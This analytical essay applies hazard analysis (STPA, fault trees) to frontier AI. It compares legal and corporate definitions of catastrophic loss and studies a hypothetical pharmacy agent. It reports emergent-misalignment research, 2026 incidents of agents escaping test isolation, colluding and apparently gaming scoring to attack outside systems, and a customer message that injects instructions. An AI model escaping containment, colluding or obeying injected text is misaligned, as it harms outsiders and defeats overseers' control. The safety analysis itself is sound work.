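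The same problem arises at the last step, when a compiler turns source code into the program that runs. A programmer may overwrite a password in memory after using it, and the compiler may remove that overwrite because it does not affect the program's output. *Witnessing Secure Compilation* (Namjoshi and Tabajara, 2019) develops a stricter refinement check that guarantees a chosen security property survives the compiler's changes. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) reviews the languages since developed for stating such requirements and the algorithms for checking them. An analyst who includes leaks in the loss set needs tools of this kind, because the transfer argument covers only losses that occur within a single history.

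### The ten ways to get too close on the ground

Leveson and Thomas divide the hazard "aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground" into sub-hazards by asking what they would need to control to prevent it. They identify deceleration, acceleration and steering, and derive ten sub-hazards from these.

| Heading | Sub-hazards |
|---|---|
| Deceleration | Too little after landing, in an abandoned takeoff or while taxiing; uneven, so that the aircraft turns towards an object; any after the speed at which the crew must continue a takeoff |
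| Acceleration | Too much while taxiing; uneven, so that the aircraft turns towards an object; too little during takeoff; any during landing or while parked; continued during an abandoned takeoff |
| Steering | Too little to follow the taxiway, runway or parking area; steering that takes the aircraft off it |

The ten sub-hazards are not exhaustive, nor are they claimed to be. They concern only the aircraft's acceleration, braking and steering, but its distance from another object also depends on how that object moves. For example, they omit the case of a fuel lorry driving into a parked aircraft.

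The list also leaves out some of the aircraft's own movements. An aircraft that crosses a runway too slowly may still be on it when another one lands, but the list mentions too little acceleration only during takeoff. An aircraft can also follow a taxiway perfectly and still hit a badly parked aircraft with its wingtip.

The three headings have some support from physics. On flat ground, if the wheels do not slide sideways, an aircraft's path depends on its starting position, its initial speed and direction, and how it then speeds up, slows down and turns. To prove that a list of sub-hazards was exhaustive, engineers could set limits on speeding up, slowing down and turning for every stage of ground operation and state their assumptions about other objects. They would then have to prove that the aircraft keeps its minimum distance if it stays within the limits and the assumptions hold. The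 aircraft could then come too close only if it broke a listed limit or an assumption was false.

A table would help the team build such a list. Five stages (taxiing, takeoff, abandoned takeoff, landing and parking), three headings, and "too much" or "too little" give 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 cells, not counting timing or uneven forces. The cell for too little acceleration while taxiing would prompt the team to think about the runway crossing. The proof would also need numbers. Leveson and Thomas's example constraint requires deceleration to begin within "TBD seconds" of landing, and engineers cannot prove anything about the stopping distance until they replace "TBD" with a figure.

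### Covering a hazard and knowing its causes

The original hazard still covers the cases that the ten sub-hazards miss, as long as it stays on the hazard list. When the lorry approaches the parked aircraft, none of the ten becomes true, but "aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground" does. The list therefore covers the collision even if nobody predicted the lorry.

The lost message in Ladkin's car bus works the same way. At Level 0, it is a single entry. At Level 1, Ladkin follows a packet from sender to receiver and finds several ways it could be lost. The bus may be broken, two packets may collide without any device noticing, or the packet may arrive damaged. Level 2 adds short circuits and cut cables. An undetected collision between packets could not be described at Level 0, because the vocabulary did not include packets, but "lost message" already covered its result.

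Ladkin then removes "lost message" from the list and relies on more specific entries, such as visible damage to a packet and undetected collisions. He does this because engineers already know remedies for these problems and have data on how well the remedies work. But the list now covers lost messages only if it includes every way to lose one.

Suppose a receiver's memory is full, so it discards an undamaged packet, as its designers intended. Ladkin says that a packet that arrives but is not received must be faulty or have reached a faulty receiver, but here neither is faulty. The more specific entries miss this case, which "lost message" would have covered.

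Engineers can list both a general failure, such as a lost message, and its specific causes. A brake that should receive a message every hundredth of a second can treat a longer silence as a lost message and switch to a backup, whatever the cause. To make such silences rare, engineers still need to know about full memories, colliding packets and cut cables, and they will find more causes each time they describe the bus in greater detail.

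## Definitions of catastrophic loss from AI

A complete hazard list is only as useful as the loss set it is based on. Legislators and developers have begun to define the losses they want to prevent the most capable AI models from causing. The dollar amounts in their definitions differ by a factor of more than 100, and several definitions also specify how the harm must occur.

### What makes a loss usable

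Core damage in a nuclear reactor is a good benchmark for these definitions. Although it is, strictly speaking, a hazard, it has most of the properties a loss needs in a top-down analysis.

People must be able to recognise the loss when it happens, as engineers can recognise damage to a reactor core. Otherwise, no accident could show that the hazard list was incomplete.

The definition should also leave out the cause. Core damage is the same loss whether a pipe burst, a flood disabled the pumps or something happened that nobody had thought of. If engineers had defined the loss as "core damage after a burst pipe", they could complete their analysis without considering the flood.

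A loss must also be bounded in time, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a listed hazard came before it. The loss can still be gradual. A reactor core may take hours to overheat, but by some point the damage has happened.

Finally, the people affected have to agree that the outcome is a loss. STPA analysts seek this agreement by asking stakeholders what they value. Core damage meets this condition less well, because engineers and regulators chose it, and people who live near a plant may care more about contaminated land. Still, hardly anyone wants a reactor core to melt, whereas people disagree about whether it would be bad for AI systems to make most decisions.

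### Deaths and dollars

California enacted SB 53, a law on developers of the largest AI models, in September 2025. In the text archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

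- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The figure of 50 emerged during the legislative process. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

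New York's RAISE Act originally had its own term and definition. An amendment replaced them with California's, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same figures and three routes as California's definition. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

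OpenAI uses two definitions. One is in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), where "severe harm" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company chose this high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

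OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. Its definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. An attack that killed 500 people would therefore meet the threshold in this document but not in OpenAI's other one. The figure of 50 covers only deaths, while California counts deaths and serious injuries together. An attack that killed 40 people and seriously injured 30 would therefore meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's figure, although OpenAI presents the figure as an example and could still count the attack.

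The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, used nearly the same figures as the *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic has since revised the policy. Google DeepMind organises its Frontier Safety Framework around "critical capability levels", which describe what a model can do.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) defines systemic risk without a minimum number of deaths or dollar losses. The risk must be specific to the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

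The code's rules for reporting incidents are much more concrete. A company has to report within two days if it knows or reasonably suspects that its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and within ten days for the death of one person.

| Definition | People | Money | Single incident required? |
|---|---|---|---|
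| California and New York | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | Yes |
| EU code, systemic risk | No figure | No figure | No |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions in economic damage | No |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 dead, as an example | $1 billion in property, as an example | Yes, in the example |

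### The same harm by another route

Suppose a cyberattack shuts down several hospitals and 60 patients die. The deaths meet California's definition if a model carried out the attack with no meaningful human oversight, but not if a criminal used the same model and directed every step.

The definition leaves out other deaths in the same way. A model could help someone build a conventional bomb, which is not one of the listed weapons. It could recommend the wrong drug dose to a hospital, which would be neither murder nor assault because nobody meant harm. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so the same attack by a smaller model would not count. Information that is already public in much the same form doesn't count either, unless the public source is an AI model of this general kind.

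The legislators set these limits partly to avoid burdening smaller companies, and they acknowledged that smaller or less advanced models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. A law also has to let companies work out when it applies to them, and a definition can do this well but still be a poor top event.

A safety analyst can keep California's figures and treat the three routes as causes. The top event would then be "a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people", and weapons assistance, unsupervised crime and evasion of control would be inputs to an OR gate below it. The analyst could add the bomb and the wrong dose as further inputs. Some link to the AI model has to remain, because otherwise an earthquake with that many casualties would count. That link can go in the system model, which specifies what the AI can affect, so that the definition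 of the loss doesn't have to include causes.

The EU code also describes its four specified risks partly by their routes, but it requires a search for other risks, so a missing route is less serious if that search finds it.

Whether manipulation counts as a catastrophic risk depends on the definition used. In April 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The later *Frontier Governance Framework* includes harmful manipulation, which the EU code requires companies to assess. However, OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and has not set tiers for it, as it has for the other three risks. It argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing before release.

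### Why a capability threshold is a cause

Developers usually decide when to add safeguards by looking at what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published safety policies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Every policy METR studied for its original report in August 2024 used capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer has to take some action. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it can give people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat.

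In hazard analysis, this ability is a cause. It belongs to one component, the model, and contributes to a loss only if someone seeks the help, makes the weapon and releases it. OpenAI's own table lists the capability and the harm it could lead to in separate columns. The distinction is especially clear for the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, which a model can reach without anyone being hurt. One way is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI is concerned that new dangers could then appear faster than people can find and control them.

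A model can also cross a threshold without a loss. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The same ability can help the owners of those systems fix the flaws.

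Harm can also come before a developer declares that a model has crossed the threshold. In July 2026, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the attack appeared to show OpenAI's models had already reached the Critical level. OpenAI later described Astra as the first model it had placed at that level. One practical reason to define losses by what happens is that people can agree that the model broke into Hugging Face even if they disagree about how capable it was.

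Capability thresholds are useful because a developer can test a model's abilities before release, without waiting for a loss such as 51 deaths. But a list of thresholds covers a loss only if every way of causing it requires a model that reaches one of them. OpenAI says it believes that only "a limited number of AI capabilities" could pose new risks of severe harm. This belief has the same role as the missing premise in a safety case, that the list includes every hazard. It could be false if, for instance, an attacker combined help from several models that were each below the threshold.

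### Five events under four definitions

Five invented events show how the definitions differ in practice:

- **Attack:** A group uses a model's expert-level advice to release a pathogen, and 3,000 people die.
- **Small harms:** A chatbot's bad medical advice contributes to 5,000 deaths over five years, each in a separate case.
- **Market failure:** Trading programs built on several developers' models set off one another's sales, and investors lose $300 billion in an afternoon.
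- **Slow transfer:** Over 20 years, governments and companies hand so many decisions to AI systems that people can no longer take them back.
- **Near miss:** A model breaks out of a test and takes over the controls of a city's water plant, but staff disconnect it before anyone is hurt.

| Event | California and New York | EU code | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* |
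|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Yes | Yes, as a weapons risk | Yes | Yes |
| Small harms | No: no single incident and no listed route | Not a specified risk, but possibly a risk to public health | The number fits, but no tracked category does | Outside the example and the four categories |
| Market failure | No: trading is not a listed route | Not a specified risk, but possibly a risk to economic security | The amount fits, but no tracked category does | The amount may fit, but none of the four categories does |
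| Slow transfer | No | Possibly, as loss of control | No, unless deaths or economic damage follow | Possibly, as loss of control |
| Near miss | No catastrophic harm, but possibly a reportable incident | A reportable serious incident | No severe harm, but evidence of capability | No severe harm, but the company would investigate |

Only the attack counts under all four definitions. A court or a company might classify some of the other events differently, especially where the answer is "possibly", and that uncertainty is a weakness of the definitions. Nuclear engineers, by contrast, rarely disagree about whether a melted core counts as core damage. A capability threshold cannot classify any of the five events, because it describes a model rather than an outcome.

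The market failure is also difficult because developers can miss it when they test their models separately. Suppose the crash requires the programs of three developers, so that removing any one would have prevented it. A fault tree would join the three with an AND gate. If each developer tests only its own model, all three can truthfully report that their model does not cause crashes by itself. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* partly addresses this by listing poor coordination and conflict between AI models among the possible sources of risk, but a company that follows the code still has to imagine how its rivals' models will behave.

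A near miss involves no loss by definition, but it can be the best evidence an analyst gets that a hazard is real. The EU code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The event at the water plant would probably not qualify, because the code treats a serious cybersecurity breach as a serious incident in itself. The company would have to report it even though nobody was hurt.

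California and New York require developers to report a "critical safety incident". One kind requires no injury, but the model must have deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour. If a model reached a water plant through an open connection without deceiving or injuring anyone, its developer might not have to report it. Loss of control that injures even one person also counts, so the injury threshold for reporting is far lower than 50 people.

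### Losses that resist definition

Some researchers think that the most serious losses from AI would not resemble an accident at all. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI systems could gradually replace people in these roles, as companies and governments that use them outcompete those that do not.
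3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them.
4. Votes and consumer choices might not make up for this, because the economy, the state and culture influence one another. Wealth from automated companies can shape laws, for example, and those laws can then speed up automation.
5. People could therefore permanently lose their influence over their own future, even if no AI system ever rebels or breaks a law.

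The argument depends most on its third step. A critic can reply that many societies support people who do no paid work, such as pensioners, and that voters can keep this arrangement in place. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that voters have power partly because states depend on them, and that no society has yet tested what happens without that dependence. For hazard analysis, the argument matters even if it is only possibly right, because the outcome it describes fails three of the four criteria. People may not recognise it while it happens, it has no obvious date, and some of those affected may welcome each step because the AI systems make better decisions or save them work.

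In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, in which one overwhelming event causes the catastrophe, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

A collapse of this kind is easier to use as a top event than gradual disempowerment, because people would notice it and could date it. The hazard, a weakened society, is hard to define because it has no clear boundary. The definitions that require a single incident could also misclassify the collapse. If the final shock were a drought, no AI model would be involved in the incident that killed people, even though AI had made the drought deadly.

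"Loss of control" appears in several of the definitions, with different meanings. In the EU code, it means that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. California and New York refer to a model evading the control of its developer or user, and do not define "loss of control" separately. OpenAI combines both meanings and adds autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

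These wordings can give different answers about the same event. Suppose thieves copy a model and run it on their own computers. Its developer can't shut down that copy, but the thieves can, so people as a whole have not lost the ability. The model hasn't evaded anyone either, since the thieves took it. Or suppose a hospital could switch off its AI system but would have to close for a month if it did. Some people would say the hospital still has control, and others would say that a switch too disruptive to use gives it no control.

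People also disagree about whether losing control of an AI is a loss or a hazard. For someone who cares only about deaths and damage, being unable to shut down a model is a hazard, because it has not yet hurt anyone. Someone who values human self-government may consider it a loss in itself. Measuring the model cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what people value.

### Replies and what they give up

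One reply is to define these losses by consequences that people can measure. For the chatbot, the loss could be a number of extra deaths per year, with no requirement that they happen in one incident. Suppose that 200 million people use it and that its advice raises their yearly risk of dying from a certain illness from 10 in 100,000 to 11 in 100,000. The number of extra deaths per year is:

> 200,000,000 × (11 − 10) / 100,000 = 2,000

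Each year 22,000 users die of the illness, 2,000 of them because of the chatbot, so the chance that the chatbot made the difference in any given case is about 1 in 11. Investigators who examined the deaths one at a time could conclude each time that the chatbot was probably not responsible, and so miss all 2,000. A statistical definition would count these deaths, but it wouldn't identify which people were harmed. Applying it also requires a good estimate of how many users would have died without the chatbot, which is hard to get once almost everybody uses one.

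For gradual disempowerment, analysts could track the share of national income paid for human work, or how often officials overrule an AI system's recommendation. Changes in these figures are easy to recognise and date, but they may not reflect changes in how much influence people have. For example, officials could overrule the system every week on trivial questions and never on important ones. A measurable definition also leaves out any loss that nobody knows how to measure, which may include much of what worries Kulveit and colleagues.

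Another approach is to define an intermediate state, as nuclear engineers did with core damage. An analyst could choose "no person or group can withdraw an AI system's authority over the payment network within one day". A bank could test for this state by holding a drill. The state has a fairly clear starting point, and the definition applies whether people lost control through a cyberattack, a contract or neglect.

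Defining the loss as an intermediate state gives up the close connection to the final loss. For reactor core damage, engineers can use the barriers around the fuel to argue for that connection. Nobody has a comparable argument that every route to disempowerment passes through the payment network, or through any other short list of states. People could keep the power to switch off every system and still lose their influence because they never want to use that power. The analyst would also have to persuade people who see no harm in the intermediate state that it is worth preventing.

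Analysts could instead keep several loss sets, since stakeholders want to avoid different losses. OpenAI already has two thresholds for severe harm, one for its own policy and a much lower one for its legal duties. A trade union could add mass unemployment, and a privacy group could add the monitoring of private conversations.

If two hazard lists use the same system model, and one is complete relative to a loss set L₁ and the other relative to a loss set L₂, then the two lists together are complete relative to L₁ ∪ L₂. Any loss in the combined set belongs to L₁ or L₂, so a hazard on at least one of the lists comes before it.

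Safeguards against different losses can conflict. A developer may want to read users' conversations to prevent the model from assisting with weapons, but a group concerned with privacy counts that monitoring as a loss. This group and one concerned with weapons can each have a complete hazard list and still disagree about whether the developer should release the model. With several loss sets, there is therefore no single answer to whether the system is acceptably safe, and someone still has to decide whose losses count for more.

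## System models with learned components

Even people who agree on a loss set need a correct system model before they can call a hazard list complete. Engineers can check much of the model of a lift or an aircraft's brakes against drawings and written specifications. An AI agent contains a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training rather than a written specification. This makes some claims in its system model much harder to justify, though others are as easy to enforce as in any other machine.

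### The four claims in a system model

An analyst who draws up a system model makes four claims about the real system:

- It consists of these components.
- Each component can do these things and nothing else.
- The components affect one another only through these channels.
- Everything else lies outside the boundary, and the system and the outside world affect each other only at the listed points.

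Let M be the set of histories that the model allows, and R the set that the real system can produce. A proof that a hazard list is complete relative to the model covers the real system only if R ⊆ M. If one of the four claims is false, R may contain a history that is missing from M. The list might still cover that history, but the proof does not guarantee it. Completeness is not harmed if M contains histories that the real system cannot produce. For example, if the model includes a fax line that nobody uses, the analysts only do some extra work.

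These claims can fail even in systems without AI. Leveson and Thomas describe how rental cars brought Washington state's car ferries to a standstill one day. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars, and nobody could drive them off until enough tow trucks arrived. An analyst could have modelled the ships, docks and crews correctly and still missed this, because they would probably have treated parked cars as inert cargo.

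### A pharmacy agent with five commands

A hypothetical online pharmacy uses an agent, a language model connected to software that carries out its commands. The agent reads customers' messages and has five commands: look up a record, issue a refund, prepare a dispatch order, ask the pharmacist for approval, and reply to the customer. The pharmacist must approve every order for a controlled drug, such as morphine.

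The owners want to prevent injury to customers, the release of private records and the loss of money. Their analysts list three hazards: a customer has a medicine or dose that is unsafe for them, someone can see a record they have no right to see, and the pharmacy has authorised a payment it does not owe. They then apply STPA's four types of unsafe control action to the five commands.

| Command | Example of an unsafe control action | Type |
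|---|---|---|
| Look up a record | The agent keeps one customer's record open while it answers another customer | Continued too long |
| Issue a refund | The agent refunds an order that it has already refunded | Given |
| Prepare a dispatch order | The agent orders penicillin for a customer with a recorded allergy to it | Given |
| Ask for approval | The agent does not ask before it orders a controlled drug | Withheld |
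| Reply to the customer | The agent passes on a recall notice after the customer has started taking the medicine | Given too late |

For the dispatch order, the analysts can also list the contexts. Approval may be unnecessary, granted, refused or pending. The record may show no allergy to the medicine, show one, or be missing. The customer's identity may be confirmed or not, and the quantity may be within the prescription or beyond it. This gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 contexts, or 96 questions, because the analysts consider each context with the command given and with it withheld. Preparing an order is hazardous whenever approval is refused or pending, and this rule settles 24 of the 48 contexts in which the agent gives the command.

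The reply to the customer fits this scheme less well. A dispatch order has a few fields, each with a limited number of values, but a reply can contain any text, including a wrong dose or somebody else's address. The analysts can sort replies into categories but cannot list every possible reply.

### Replacing the commands with a command line

The agent would be more useful if it could handle tasks nobody had planned for, such as repairing a badly formatted delivery file from a supplier. Suppose the owners replace its five commands with a general command line, which lets it type any instruction the pharmacy's server can run. An ordinary English keyboard has 95 printable characters, so there are 95²⁰, or about 3.6 × 10³⁹, possible strings of exactly 20 characters. Most are meaningless as instructions, but the analysts cannot list the rest.

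STPA's four types still cover each instruction, because the agent has to either give it or withhold it. But the analysts no longer have a finite list of commands to apply the types to. They could treat "run an instruction" as a single command, but that, like a catch-all hazard, would give a designer no usable constraint. Leveson and Thomas warn against labelling an arrow "Command" when analysts know what kind of command it carries. Here the analysts have no better label, because the arrow can carry any instruction.

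The number of contexts is also unbounded, because whether an instruction is safe can depend on any file or program on the server, and the agent can create more of them. If the analysts record only whether each file is present, ten new files multiply the number of contexts by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. An instruction that was harmless one day may do something different the next because of a file the agent wrote in between.

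There is also no general test for whether a script will ever prepare a dispatch order. For any program A that does not prepare orders, we can write a script that runs A and then prepares one. The script prepares its order only if A finishes, and no mechanical procedure can identify all the programs that never finish, as the discussion of Cook's work explained. Strictly, this result applies to machines with unlimited memory, but a real server's states, though finite in number, are still far too many to check.

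Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, make a similar distinction among systems that reconfigure themselves at runtime. Some choose from a fixed set of options that engineers have shown to be safe in all conditions. Others choose from a fixed set but must first confirm that the conditions for the chosen option hold. In the third and hardest case, engineers either cannot define the options in advance or cannot show in advance that they are safe, so the system has to assess each one as it arises. The pharmacy's dispatch order resembles the second case, but access to the command line puts the agent in the third.

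The three hazards still apply after the change, whatever a script does. But the owners can no longer claim that their list of unsafe control actions is complete, and the agent may now be able to harm people who have nothing to do with the pharmacy.

### No specification and no refinement proof

A conventional refund program has a specification, such as "refund the price paid if the goods come back within 30 days". Programmers can check the code against it and, for a small program, prove that the code satisfies it. Developers of a language model adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs score well on a vast number of examples. The pharmacy's owners can tell the agent in writing never to order a controlled drug without approval, but the weights were set before they wrote this instruction. The model receives the instruction as input text, so no one can check the weights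 by tracing how they were derived from it.

A refinement proof would have to connect "the agent orders controlled drugs only after approval" with the arithmetic inside the network. Part of this is easy, because ordinary software turns a particular output into a dispatch order. The engineers would also have to show that the network produces that output only if the pharmacist has approved, in every possible conversation about a controlled drug. They cannot check every conversation, and they do not know how to divide the network into parts that they could verify separately.

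Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, contrast neural networks with a power grid. Engineers can divide a grid into generators, transformers and breakers, study the connections, and combine the failure rates of the parts. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that neural networks are not well suited to this kind of analysis, despite research into their internal workings. They add that how a model makes decisions changes with fine-tuning and new releases. The pharmacy's supplier could replace the language model without changing anything in the analysts' diagram.

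### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The pharmacy might fine-tune its agent on old dispatch records and test it on recent ones. Good results would be weak evidence of how the agent answers a worried customer, because training on one task can change a model's behaviour on others.

The best-known evidence is emergent misalignment, an effect that Jan Betley and colleagues reported and named in 2025. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code that users had not asked for and were not warned about. On unrelated questions, the model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, none of which appeared in the training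 examples.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 20% on eight questions the researchers had picked afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is fairer, since picking questions after seeing the answers inflates the rate.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 240 unfinished sentences instead of the eight questions. They counted an effect only if a model trained on insecure code did significantly worse than the same model trained on secure code. Given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", a model trained on secure code continued with "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the 12 open models showed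 it in both training runs, and three more showed it in one.

The two consistent open models each had more than 200 billion weights. Size may explain why *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a decline in all four models it covers. The two open models among them also have more than 200 billion weights.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that such rates mean much by themselves. When they scored one set of answers with different automated judges and cut-offs, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small model on harmless but odd material. It gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% of the time after training on texts about bodily waste. Part of the effect may therefore come from training on unusual material, whether or not it is harmful.

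This is a serious objection to the idea that insecure code gives a model a malicious character. It makes the problem worse for someone who relies on a system model, because it suggests that even harmless fine-tuning can change behaviour far from the trained task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found something similar when fine-tuning on human answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones caused some too.

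Developers may be able to avoid much of the misalignment by stopping training earlier. Schreiber and Goldstein found that, in the seven training runs where open models became misaligned, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task before the misalignment appeared. Zhang and colleagues, however, mostly found more misalignment as a model fitted its training examples better. Changing the schedule of one kind of training did not produce a model that fitted the examples equally well and behaved clearly better. Both results could be right, since a model may learn to perform a task well and only later fit the examples as closely as it can.

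Tests can also miss a change that has already happened. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate rose to 25% when it was instructed to format its answers like code.

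These results don't add an entry to the pharmacy's table of unsafe control actions, because whether an order is hazardous in a given context depends on the customer and the medicine, however the agent came to prepare it. They matter in STPA's last step, where the analysts look for reasons the agent might give a hazardous order. A mention of fishing or the format of a message could be such a reason, and few analysts would think to include either. If the agent has a command line, changed behaviour can also include actions that are not in the table.

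### Broken boundaries and unlisted channels in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 directly tested claims about channels and boundaries. In the first, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a cybersecurity evaluation. After a brief independent investigation, METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

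In a model of 1,200 isolated agents, an analyst can study one agent and apply the result to all. If any agent can reach any other, there are 719,400 possible pairs, and groups can do things that no single agent would. METR also judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked. An analyst who modelled only the agents and their targets would have left out the scoring system, which was apparently the component that mattered most to the attack.

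In the other incident, three Anthropic models breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, Anadolu Agency reported. The tests dated back to April, so the false assumption that their boundary was closed had lasted for months before the public learned of it. In a model of a closed test, nobody outside can be harmed, so a hazard list could have been complete relative to that model without any entry about outsiders.

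Both incidents happened in tests of agents' ability to attack computers, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary agent would cross a boundary. They are better evidence that analysts can misjudge whether a system is closed, because companies with unusual expertise wrongly believed that their test environments were.

The pharmacy diagram relies on similar assumptions. It shows customers sending information to the agent, but a language model processes information and instructions as the same kind of text. A customer who writes "the manager has approved my refund" may in effect be giving a command through a channel that the analysts drew as carrying information.

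### Obedience and human controllers

Defenders of STPA can reply that the method never required a well-behaved agent, since Leveson and Thomas state that a control structure does not assume obedience. In their diagram of air traffic, the arrow from the controllers to the flight crew means only that there is a way to send instructions. The radio may fail, the instruction may be wrong, or the pilots may ignore it, sometimes for good reason.

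STPA also treats both people and software as controllers. A pilot's beliefs about the aircraft correspond to a computer's process model, and the pilot's procedures correspond to its algorithm. Analysts have included pilots in control structures for years, even though nobody has a full specification of a pilot. On this view, a language model is another controller that may not follow instructions.

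This is a good reply to the claim that analysts must predict what the agent will do, since the pharmacy's table already includes the case where the agent ignores the approval rule. However, the reply covers only the commands and channels that the analysts have drawn. STPA prompts them to consider what happens if an agent disobeys an instruction, but not what happens if it sends a message through a channel missing from the diagram. People can also use missing channels, for example when a pharmacist telephones a friend.

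The comparison with people is weaker in other respects. Employers know how pharmacists train, how many forms they can sign in an hour and what mistakes they make when tired, but they have had far less time to learn about any particular language model before its successor is released.

Copies of a model also share their faults. One pharmacist's strange belief about a medicine affects one branch, but if 500 branches use the same model instead of 500 pharmacists, the same message can mislead the model at every branch on the same day. A second copy may therefore be little help in checking the first, just as a backup timer is little help if the same power surge disables both it and the main switch.

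### STPA and probabilistic risk assessment applied to AI

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a proposed arrangement in which an AI company does internal research with an agent it does not fully trust, and software and people check the agent's work. Mylius lists six losses, all from the company's point of view, including lost intellectual property, lost productivity and damage to its reputation. The analysis pursues only the first. It takes 18 hazards from a threat model that Mylius assumes already exists, and follows one of them.

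The most useful results concern the company's staff. In one unsafe control action, the responsible team delays shutting down the system after discovering a problem. Mylius traces this to pressure to finish research, a mistaken belief that closer monitoring would be enough, and security staff who lack the authority to insist on a shutdown. A developer who looked only at the model's capabilities could easily miss all three causes.

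This is a reasonable demonstration, and Mylius is open about its narrow scope, but it provides little evidence of completeness. The hazards came from outside the procedure, so STPA could not show whether the list of eighteen was missing any. The analysis also leaves out pre-deployment testing, although both 2026 incidents happened during tests. Mylius suggests that companies try STPA on a real system and compare its findings with those of their current methods, which would be a better test than an example on paper.

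Mylius also cites Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), who used case studies to show how unsafe control actions in narrower AI systems can lead to losses. Narrow systems are easier to analyze with STPA because designers can usually list what these systems do.

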